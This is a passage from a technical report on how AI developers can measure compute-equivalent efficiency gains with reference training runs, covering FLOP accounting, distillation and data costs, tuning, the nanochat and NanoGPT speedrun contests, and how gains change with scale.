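Interpolating on compute itself would give 2.57 × 10²⁰ and a gain of 3.9. Fitting a straight line to all four points on the logarithmic scale would give 2.49 × 10²⁰ and a gain of 4.0. The method hardly matters as long as the ladder has runs close to the target on both sides. Extending the line well beyond the largest run would be much riskier. The gain may also differ at other sizes.

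#### The error in the result

In the example, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.07. An error of 0.01 in the loss therefore changes the estimated compute by a factor of 2^(0.01/0.07), or about 10 percent. On a curve half as steep, the same error would change the estimate by 22 percent.

Two runs of the same recipe end at slightly different losses if they start from different random seeds, which set the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. The developer should repeat the runs on either side of the target with several seeds and average the losses. Suppose this leaves a standard error of 0.005 in the loss at the target, which is equivalent to 5 percent in compute. If the baseline is equally uncertain, the two errors combine to about 7 percent, and the 95 percent range for the gain is roughly 3.6 to 4.7. The developer should report that range with the central figure.

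These final runs must use new seeds, because a developer that tries many settings and keeps the best result is partly selecting for luck. METR ran into this when it had AI agents try to speed up the NanoGPT speedrun, a public training contest. Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but METR found no improvement over the starting point when it retested their final solutions. It did at least 40 reruns of every solution that was claimed to be an improvement. Few developers could afford 40 repeats of a large run, but a handful of new seeds removes most of this bias.

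### Counting operations

Developers rarely count operations one by one. For a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, they use an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

When the model reads a token and predicts the next one, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 2 billion parameters that trains on 20.3 billion tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (2.03 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.44 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the amount in the example.

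The formula greatly overstates the compute of a mixture-of-experts model if it includes every parameter, because such a model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Suppose the model in the example had 16 billion parameters and used 2 billion of them for any one token. With all 16 billion in the formula, the run would seem to take almost 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a gain of 4.1 would look like a halving of efficiency. The developer should count only the active parameters. It should likewise exclude the rows of large lookup tables that a token does not use, because the model does not multiply by them.

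Long texts cause the opposite error, an undercount, because the formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other in the attention layers. If every token attends to all the earlier ones, this work adds about T / (12 × d) of the formula's total, where T is the text length in tokens and d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token). At a width of 2,048, this adds 17 percent for texts of 4,096 tokens and more than triples the total for texts of 65,536 tokens. A developer that changes its text length between reports has to calculate this part separately.

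Low-precision arithmetic saves time without reducing the FLOP count. Chips such as NVIDIA's H100 can do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but an operation counts as one FLOP in either format. The count may even rise a little if the coarser arithmetic forces the developer to train for longer. Multiplying the count by a conversion factor would mix the speed of the chip into a measure of the recipe, so it is cleaner to report the plain count and say how much of the run used each format.

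The developer must also choose whether to count the operations that the recipe requires or those that the chips perform. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again when needed. A run that does this throughout performs about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The lower count is better for a reference run because the extra work depends mostly on how much memory the chips have, but the developer must use the same convention for the baseline.

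### Data, teacher models and other work outside the run

The final training run is only part of the work behind a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for deciding what to count towards legal compute thresholds, above which a developer may face extra obligations. The first is to count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including unnecessary operations, data preparation and the training of models it later discards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, had recommended a narrower count in 2024, covering only end-to-end training and leaving out recomputation and discarded branches. *Practical Principles* argues that this would let developers omit much of their work.

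Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure did not include the cost of making DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs V3 had partly learned from. Learning from another model's outputs is called distillation, and the stronger model is called the teacher.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can change a reference figure by a lot. Suppose that half of the 20 billion training tokens in the example are synthetic, and that a teacher model with 5 billion parameters generated them. At two operations per parameter and token, generating them took 2 × (5 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ FLOP. Adding this to the training run gives 3.44 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the gain falls from 4.1 to 2.9. Measurement error in the example cannot explain a drop this large. The compute for generating the data belongs in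 the total because, without the data, the current recipe could not reach the target with the same training compute.

The compute used to train the teacher is harder to account for. If the teacher learned from a trillion tokens, its training took 3 × 10²² FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as the reference run. Counting all of that toward one small run would put the gain at 0.03, which is unreasonable for a teacher that the developer built for other purposes and uses in many projects. But counting none of it hides the run's dependence on the teacher. By the time of a reference run, the developer will nearly always own a model that is far better than the target and can teach the new one. It has no such teacher when it trains its best model yet, so a gain that comes from imitating a stronger model may be impossible to repeat at the frontier.

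One solution is to train a second ladder without the teacher's data and publish both gains, along with the teacher's size and training compute. In the example, if the current recipe needs 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP without synthetic text, the second gain is 2.5, and readers can see how much the company's progress relies on its older models. This is more informative than forbidding teachers that are better than the target, which would make the reference run less like the company's real training, which increasingly uses synthetic data.

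Filtering the training text also takes compute. A small model with 100 million parameters that grades a trillion tokens of web text uses 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly as much as the whole reference run. Because the developer will use the filtered text many times, it makes sense to assign each run a share of the filtering compute in proportion to the tokens it uses. If the filter keeps 50 billion tokens and the reference run uses 10 billion of them, the run's share is a fifth, or 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Counting both this share and the synthetic data, the gain is 2.6.

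Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that others have made freely available, because it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into an open dataset and everyone can use it anyway. But the exemption can change a developer's measured gain even when the training text is the same. If the developer in the example had downloaded its 10 billion synthetic tokens instead of generating them, its gain would be 4.1 rather than 2.9. The developer should at least list exempted resources next to the figure. The exemption should also not cover resources the developer itself has recently released, since it could otherwise publish part of its work to avoid counting the compute behind it. Casper and colleagues suggest a period of about six months for this rule.

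They would also leave out compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as by removing images of child abuse from the data. Leaving it out matters for a legal threshold, which shouldn't discourage precautions. In a reference run, this work probably uses little compute, so it can be either counted or left out, as long as the choice is the same for every run.

Some of the entries will be estimates. A developer that buys synthetic text from another company usually doesn't know the size of the model that generated it, and has to estimate the compute from the price. Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates if the developer publishes an itemised account that an auditor can check. For a reference run, an itemised account also lets readers who disagree with a rule recalculate the gain.

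### Tuning runs and failed runs

Before the final runs, a developer tries out learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, usually in smaller runs. If the developer in the example made 40 tuning runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP each, they would add 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to the total. With the compute for the data also included, the total would be 7.84 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the gain only 1.3. But this calculation counts tuning for the new recipe and not for the baseline. If last year's tuning took the same amount of compute, including it would raise the gain to 1.8, but that figure would mostly reflect how long the staff kept searching for better settings.

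In public contests, searching for improvements takes far more compute than the final run. One contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that he had spent about $3,000 of his own money on 18 records, or about $170 each, while a single record run cost around a dollar. Automated searches use more compute. In May 2026, Prime Intellect reported that AI agents competing in a branch of the contest that counts training steps had made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 chip-hours, and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

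The main figure should leave out the compute used to search for good training settings. Adding that compute to a single run would make almost any new method look wasteful, but the developer will reuse the settings in much larger runs, where the savings may be many times the compute used in the search. The developer should still fix a tuning budget in advance, allow the baseline the same budget, and report how much compute it used for tuning. Otherwise, a gain may come entirely from a longer search.

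AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has two sets of rules for tuning. Both measure the time an algorithm takes to reach fixed targets on several tasks, using the same hardware. Under the external tuning rules, entrants submit an algorithm with a range of permitted settings. The organisers draw five combinations from the range for each task and score the fastest. The time of the other four does not count, but since every entrant gets the same small number of attempts, an algorithm that works only with exactly the right settings does badly. Under the self-tuning rules, the algorithm must find its own settings during the timed run.

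The external rules suit a reference run better than the self-tuning rules. A developer could allow each recipe, say, 20 tuning runs at a tenth of the target's compute. The self-tuning rules would be a more demanding test, because they would measure how much compute someone needs if they have the recipe but no experience with it.

Failed runs also need a rule. If a chip breaks down and the developer has to repeat part of the training, the recipe didn't cause the failure, and the wasted compute can be reported on a separate line. If the training becomes unstable and the loss shoots up, the recipe did cause it, and the wasted compute counts towards the recipe's total. Suppose one in four runs of a new recipe fails because of instability, always near the end. The developer then needs 1.33 attempts on average for each success, which reduces the gain from 4.1, for the training run alone, to 3.1.

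### FLOP, chip-hours and money

A recipe that needs fewer operations will usually be faster and cheaper too, but time and cost also fall for other reasons. The number of chip-hours is

chip-hours = FLOP / (3,600 × operations per second that each chip achieves).

The speed in this formula depends on the chip and on how fully the software uses it. Cost is chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, which changes with the market. A developer could halve its costs by negotiating a better contract.

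nanochat, a public project by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, shows how far the measures can diverge. As nanochat's *Leaderboard* explains, contestants try to outperform the largest GPT-2 model of 2019 as quickly as possible on a machine with eight H100s. The target is a score of 0.256525 on CORE, which combines 22 tests. Willison (2026) reproduces Karpathy's comparison of the costs. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at $8 per chip and hour, for about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy passed its score in 3.04 hours for about $73. This is a fall in cost of roughly 600 times over seven years, or 2.5 times a year.

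The cost fell about 600-fold because the number of chip-hours fell from 5,376 to about 24, a factor of 220, and the price per chip-hour fell from $8 to about $3, a factor of 2.7. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy attributes the progress to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. Only better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, and the comparison does not show how much of the 220-fold fall they account for. METR mentions an estimate that the compute for a model at GPT-2's level has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, and the cost even further. This is a larger fall in cost than Karpathy's 600-fold, so the two estimates must differ in their targets, dates or counting rules.

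The public FLOP count for the January run is 4.33 × 10¹⁹. The run took 3.04 hours, so each chip averaged about 495 trillion operations a second, half its theoretical maximum for 16-bit arithmetic. With the same recipe, better software could have cut the time by no more than half.

The next leaderboard entry, in February 2026, brought the time to 2.91 hours. Karpathy had switched to 8-bit arithmetic and a somewhat larger model with less training. According to the instructions for contestants, each 8-bit training step is of slightly lower quality but much faster. The time saved is therefore a poor guide to the number of operations, which may have gone up. A larger batch size then brought the time to 2.76 hours. In March, switching the training data to ClimbMix, a ready-made dataset from NVIDIA, cut it to 2.02 hours, by far the largest of the three improvements. The new data improved the recipe,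 but the measured time leaves out the compute NVIDIA used to make the dataset.

nanochat also shows why interpolation is useful. The contestants only have to beat the target, and they overshoot it by different amounts. The 2.76-hour run scored 0.2602, and the 2.02-hour run 0.2571. With a ladder, Karpathy could have estimated the time to exactly 0.2565 for both, and the improvement between them would probably have come out slightly smaller.

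### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun is closer to a reference run with a loss target, and it has a much longer history. Contestants in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) race to train a language model on eight H100s to a loss of 3.28 or lower on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had reached about that loss in 45 minutes. Contestants may change the architecture, the optimizer and the software, but not the sequence of training tokens. Because results vary between runs, they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1 percent significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

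Since the training text is fixed, the contest excludes gains from better data. It also leaves out ideas that people tried without success, as METR (2026) points out.

By early 2025 the contestants had cut the time to 3 minutes, using 0.73 billion tokens compared with 10 billion in Karpathy's reproduction. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record then stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, when a new series of improvements began. In October 2026 it stood at 39.9 seconds. On October 28, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) announced a run of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times as fast as the first.

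Up to early 2025, the improvement was a factor of 14 measured in tokens and 15 measured in time. The two figures are so close partly by chance. Contestants made the software faster in that period, but they also added components that increased the processing time for every token.

The descriptions of the records give a rough idea of where the savings came from.

| Change | Time before and after | Source of the saving |
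|---|---|---|
| Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 min | Fewer training tokens, so fewer FLOP |
| New version of PyTorch, the programming library | 13.1 to 12.0 min | Software speed |
| Lower-precision activations | 8.2 to 7.8 min | Faster arithmetic and data transfer |
| Faster exchange of gradients between chips | 180.8 to 179.4 s | Communication speed |
| Removal of one layer | 163.9 to 163.0 s | Fewer FLOP per token |
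| Combined program for one step of the network | 109.2 to 106.9 s | Software speed |
| Smaller attention vectors and more 8-bit arithmetic | 73.8 to 67.8 s | Both FLOP and speed |
| Table of word sequences, new optimizer, fewer layers, 8-bit arithmetic and other changes | 67.6 to 39.9 s | Both FLOP and speed |
| Hints from a very large lookup table | 39.9 to 6.7 s | Lookups in place of training |

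Between January 2025 and the 67.6-second record, training became 3.2 times as fast. Judging by Brunborg's one-line descriptions, about 25 of the records in that period changed only the software or the number format, and together they made training about 1.3 times as fast. The true contribution of such changes is probably larger, because many other records combined a change in the method with faster code. Treating the whole fall in time as a compute-equivalent gain therefore overstates the progress in FLOP.

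An improvement in the method can reduce the number of training steps but make each step slower. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a small change to the attention layers that allowed 30 fewer training steps and saved 0.6 seconds. If the schedule was still about 1,450 steps, as in a record from two months earlier, the change removed 2 percent of the steps but only 0.7 percent of the time, presumably because each step became a little slower. A count of steps would overstate this gain, and only a full FLOP count would measure it correctly.

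The time also depends on what is included in the measurement. After record 21, Jordan banned a compiler setting that saved about 3 seconds of training but added about 25 minutes of untimed preparation. He also started timing ten steps that had not counted before. Under the new rules, the same program took 179.8 seconds instead of 176, and 180.8 with a newer version of PyTorch. FLOP counts are less sensitive to such changes, which is the main reason to prefer them for a series meant to last for years.

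Where times matter, contest entrants correct for differences between machines by rerunning the previous record on their own hardware and reporting the difference. In a case that METR describes, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the entrant's machine took 86.74 seconds to run the same program and 86.22 to run the improved one. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the old record to get a new record of 85.58. A developer can do the same with a reference run by repeating one baseline run for each report. If the old recipe no longer ends at its old loss, something in the software or the test has changed.

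Brunborg's 6.7 seconds is the hardest result to interpret. He used the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow which sequences in 37 billion tokens. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints greatly reduce the loss on passages that recur only occasionally, such as quotations from *Moby-Dick*. On some of these, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record model's loss is 0.03 to 0.19.

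Looking up a table takes very few floating-point operations, so the saving would look like a huge advance in efficiency on a FLOP count. But the run now draws on about 50 times as much text as the early-2025 record used for training, and needs the memory to store it. A model that reaches a loss of 3.28 with the help of a table has also probably learned less than one that reaches it alone. A developer should decide before the first report whether a reference model may use such a table. If it may, the account should include the table's size and the work of building it.

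## How the size of the reference run changes the answer

The runs in the worked example took at most 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, but a production run may take 10²⁶. A reference figure from the smaller runs applies to the models a company sells only if the efficiency gain is the same at both sizes. Some gains grow with the size of the run, and others shrink or disappear.

### Two scaling curves

Researchers often add a constant to the power law for loss:

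L(C) = E + A · C^(−b),

where E is the irreducible loss, the part of the error that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. A and b differ between recipes, and a larger b means a steeper curve. If an old and a new recipe reach the same loss with C_old and C_new, E cancels out and

gain = C_old / C_new = (A_old / A_new)^(1/b_old) · C_new^(b_new/b_old − 1).

When both recipes have the same b, the last exponent is zero, the gain is the same at every size, and the curves of L − E against compute are parallel on logarithmic scales. With b_old = 0.050 and b_new = 0.055, the exponent is 0.1, and the gain grows by 26 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. With b_new = 0.045, the exponent is −0.1, and the gain shrinks as compute increases.

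The table shows three invented recipes that all have a gain of 3 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Curve of the new recipe | Gain at 10¹⁸ | Gain at 10²⁰ | Gain at 10²² | Gain at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel to the old one | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 percent steeper | 1.9 | 3 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| 10 percent shallower | 4.8 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.75 |

A developer that tested only at 10²⁰ FLOP would report a gain of 3 for both recipes. For the steeper recipe, that is a quarter of the gain at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer would put the effective compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it is really about 1.2 × 10²⁷. The shallower recipe's curve crosses the old recipe's at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Beyond that point, the shallower recipe needs more compute than the one it replaced.

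### Estimates from the history of language models

The standard estimate that training methods improve about threefold a year assumes that the improvement is proportionally the same for small and large training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to relate each model's loss to its number of parameters, its training tokens and its date. In its equation, better methods have the same effect as multiplying the parameters and data by factors that grow exponentially with time. These factors are the same for every model from 2020, whether it took 10¹⁸ FLOP or 10²³ to train, and whoever trained it.

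On this basis, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. With updated data, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a wider interval, from 1.5× to 64× a year around a central estimate of 3×. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 22,000×.

They had doubts about that number. Nothing in their dataset directly showed a gain of even 10,000-fold, and they named scale dependence as a specific reason for caution. They also tried equations in which the slopes of the curves change over time. These fitted almost as well as the main one, so they could not tell from the data whether the curves were parallel. In a simpler check, they measured how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen. It halved every 5.9 months for the level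 of GPT-2 but only every 14.9 months for that of Megatron-LM, another 2019 model, so the choice of target alone changed the rate by a factor of 2.5.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions that could account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to measure its contribution. They swapped older components into a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

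| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization (rescaling of values) before each block of the network | The same normalization after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW, the usual optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler one | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
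| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Less than 1.05 |

Multiplying separately measured gains overstates progress. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four older components together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, whereas the separate results had implied a factor of 3.55. They compare the ablations to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than in the Model T because nothing around it fits. Patel and Han's experiment seems to show a similar effect. Their gains of 12.0 from data and 3.7 from models multiply to 44, but the joint improvement they measured, 1.57× a year, comes to only about 15 over the six years. A reference run avoids this error because the developer trains complete recipes.

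All the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, together improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and was the standard architecture until about 2017. From other studies, they added factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying all four factors gives about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

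They then tested whether differences in the slopes of the scaling curves explained the rest. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each architecture. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the fitted exponent b was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with components from around 2017, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers' curves are nearly parallel, so the benefit of the later components changes little with size. The LSTM's curve is much flatter, so the transformer's advantage over it grows with size.

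The second size-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and tokens. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most additional compute into larger models. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the tokens. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and tokens should grow at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference between the rules from the Chinchilla formula, without training models to compare them. The formula gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

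The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the total gain from 2012 to 2023 as a factor of 6,930. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, the two scale-dependent changes (the transformer and Chinchilla) account for 91 percent of the gain when extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the assumed frontier of 2025. The changes that help equally at every size contribute less than a factor of 10. A later revision of the paper lowered the 2023 total to 3,360 and the share of the scale-dependent changes to 88 percent. The revised total is the product of 352 for the transformer, 3.7 for Chinchilla and 2.6 for everything else. Because gains multiply, the percentages are shares of the logarithm of the total.

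Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, drew a similar distinction between compute-independent advances, which give about the same gain at low and high compute, and compute-dependent advances, which help in larger runs but do little or even harm at low compute. They tested several changes at two model sizes with nanoGPT, a small public program for training GPT-2-style models. The compute-independent changes together gave a gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller models worse but roughly matched the baseline as model size increased.

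Josephson (2025), a co-author of the work, explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the factor of 3.5 comes from layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention. FlashAttention calculates attention faster without changing the number of operations, so it should not count in a measure based on FLOP. The experiments also did not establish most of the classifications. Josephson says that the team relied partly on the literature, for instance on whether a method appeared in models of all sizes or only in the largest, and did not test the classifications at many scales. Two sizes are enough to detect a slope, but more are needed to tell whether it stays the same.

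### Extending the curves

The largest gains in this history are extrapolations. Epoch AI quotes two gains of the transformer over the LSTM from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the gain follows a power law, its exponent is

log(26 / 6.3) / log(30) ≈ 0.42.

Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives 26 × (3.3 × 10⁶)^0.42, or about 13,600 with the unrounded exponent. Small errors in the two measurements would change this result greatly.

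| Assumption about the two gains | Exponent | Gain at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.42 | 13,600 |
| First really 20 percent higher, second 20 percent lower | 0.30 | 1,800 |
| First really 20 percent lower, second 20 percent higher | 0.54 | 98,000 |

An error of 20 percent is realistic. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 7.9 for the modern transformer over the LSTM when they compared fitted curves, but 5.9 when they compared individual training runs at the same loss. Their revised curves imply an exponent of 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. With the same starting gain of 26, that exponent would give a gain of 8,800 at 10²³ FLOP instead of 13,600.

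They tested the sensitivity of their total, 3,360, by changing the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction. When they held the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP to the measured values, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent and let the whole curve move, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first test is fairer because it stays consistent with the measurements, but its range still covers almost two orders of magnitude. The two scale-dependent changes remained the largest contributors throughout, so that conclusion is more robust than the total.

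Estimates of what the transformer contributed show how much depends on method.

| Estimate | Compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs, first version | 10¹⁵ | 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs, first version | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, from published translation results | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ | 20 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated, revised version | 1.3 × 10²² | 352 |
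| Ho and colleagues, statistical fit | 10²² | 6.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical fit | 10²⁵ | 7.2 |

Differences between the baselines hardly explain a fiftyfold disagreement at about 10²² FLOP. The translation systems included convolutional networks, and Ho and colleagues compared transformers with every other architecture in their data. In Ho and colleagues' equation, the transformer lowers the loss by one fixed percentage, so the gain could barely change with the size of the run, whatever the data looked like. Gundlach and colleagues allowed the gain to change with size, but their largest LSTM run used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP.

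Curves can also be wrong because the old recipe makes no sense at the new size. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a model built by the 2020 rule would have 34 trillion parameters and only about 480 billion training tokens. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives Chinchilla a gain of about 130 over that model, but nobody would train it. At the size of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, the formula gives a gain of about 26, while Ho and colleagues calculated a gain of 4 by a different method.

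### Disputes over the history

Epoch AI gives considerable weight to scale dependence but does not consider it proven. Gundlach and colleagues experimented between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated as far as 10²³, and the slope might change over the extrapolated range. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than inventions that need larger runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives its author's impression that changes to the core learning method amount to the transformer plus perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018. That impression comes largely from Gundlach and colleagues, so it is hardly separate evidence.

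Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts the paper's main finding in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* and uses the paper's curves to estimate the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025. If compute grows as it did historically, the gain is 21,400-fold, which is a doubling about every 7 months. If compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of it comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A company that had repeated a 10¹⁸ FLOP reference run over those years would have reported one large jump and very little afterwards.

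Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated scale dependence, because they treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of 2. One study that Forethought cites estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another estimates 20 at 10²⁰, but both find that the gain grows with compute. Small runs also fail to measure improvements in stability. Patel and Han suggest that much research on models served to make very large runs possible, by preventing gradients from exploding or memory from running out. These problems don't arise in small runs.

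A separate dispute is whether small runs can at least show which improvements will scale. Tom Davidson told Josephson's team that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few people can do frontier runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which may be enough to show a scale-dependent gain. If so, a reference run can be smaller than a production run, but it has to be much larger than the academic experiments.

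### Gains that shrink and rankings that reverse

Most of the gains in the history above grow with scale, so a small reference run understates progress. Gains from a new optimizer can instead shrink with scale, in which case a small run overstates it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 optimizers, each carefully tuned, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Muon, which saved many tokens in the NanoGPT speedrun, was up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in the smallest models but only 1.1 times as efficient in the largest. Based on curves fitted to 16 runs, the paper predicts that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

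Other researchers have found no such decline. In *Muon* (2025), the optimizer reached any given loss with 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's FLOP, and its advantage grew slightly with model size. But the researchers reused settings from one optimizer for the other, which Wen and colleagues warn can make comparisons unfair. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone could double the speed of a widely copied AdamW baseline, as large a gain as many new optimizers had claimed. If a baseline is tuned well at some sizes and badly at others, the measured advantage will change with size because of the tuning, not the recipes.

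A crossing may also disappear when researchers fix its cause. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) tested a version of Muon that holds the overall size of the model's weight matrices constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version kept a speedup of 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 10 percent for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion, it finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. An extrapolated curve applies to one version of a method, and developers tend to fix methods that stop working.

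A developer can make a reference run larger by using more parameters or more tokens. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage fell as models grew but rose with the amount of data, up to a point. Muon was the best optimizer at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla study recommended, but two other optimizers, Soap and Kron, were better at eight times that ratio. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared models after fine-tuning, a later training stage. They found that with enough pretraining data, AdamW gives the better fine-tuned model, and that larger models need fewer tokens per parameter for this to happen. A company could therefore rank the two optimizers one way on a pretraining loss target and the opposite way on a benchmark target.

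The best data choice can change with a small increase in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how often to repeat a limited body of text. For a model with 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139. Filtering matters more for a reference run. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small compute but became less useful as compute grew, until no filtering was best. Patel and Han expect something similar of their own results, because a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text and a large one has plenty. Data accounted for most of the gain in their experiment, so it is unclear whether the total gain would rise or fall at the frontier.

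### Choosing the sizes

A developer has to extrapolate to its largest runs, but it can shorten the extrapolation and publish its assumptions. It should set at least three loss targets that its current recipe reaches at sizes a factor of ten or more apart, and report the gain at each. In the example of the steeper recipe, the gains would be 3.0 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.8 at 10²¹ and 4.8 at 10²². On a log-log plot, a straight line through these gains has a slope of 0.1, and extending it gives a gain of about 12 at 10²⁶. The developer should report the extended figure separately and label it as an extrapolation.

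The range around the extrapolated gain depends strongly on the largest run. Suppose each measured gain has a standard error of 7 percent, as in the earlier example. With runs at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, the 95 percent range for the gain at 10²⁶ is roughly 7 to 19. With runs at 10²⁰, 10²² and 10²⁴, it is 10 to 15. These ranges cover only measurement error and assume that the line stays straight, which no calculation from small runs can guarantee. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling laws from small models unreliable, and work that traced the disagreement between the 2020 rule and Chinchilla partly to small-scale experiments.

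Larger reference runs take more compute than their own size suggests, because the developer also needs a result from the old recipe. At 10²⁴ FLOP the gain in the example is 7.5, so the old recipe needs 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the same loss. Together the two runs take 8.5 percent of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP production run, while the pair at 10²² takes less than 0.1 percent. A reasonable compromise is to do the smaller runs for every report and the largest only once a year. Alternatively, the developer could use a production run of the old recipe as the baseline, if it measured that run's loss on the same text.

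Reference runs also have to grow as the developer's production runs grow. When a reference run becomes too small, replacing its target may only restore the old size. The developer can publish a rule in advance that ties the size of its reference runs to that of its production runs, for example that each year's largest reference run will use at least 0.1 percent of the compute of the previous year's largest production run. Such a rule also stops the developer from choosing the size at which its gain looks best.

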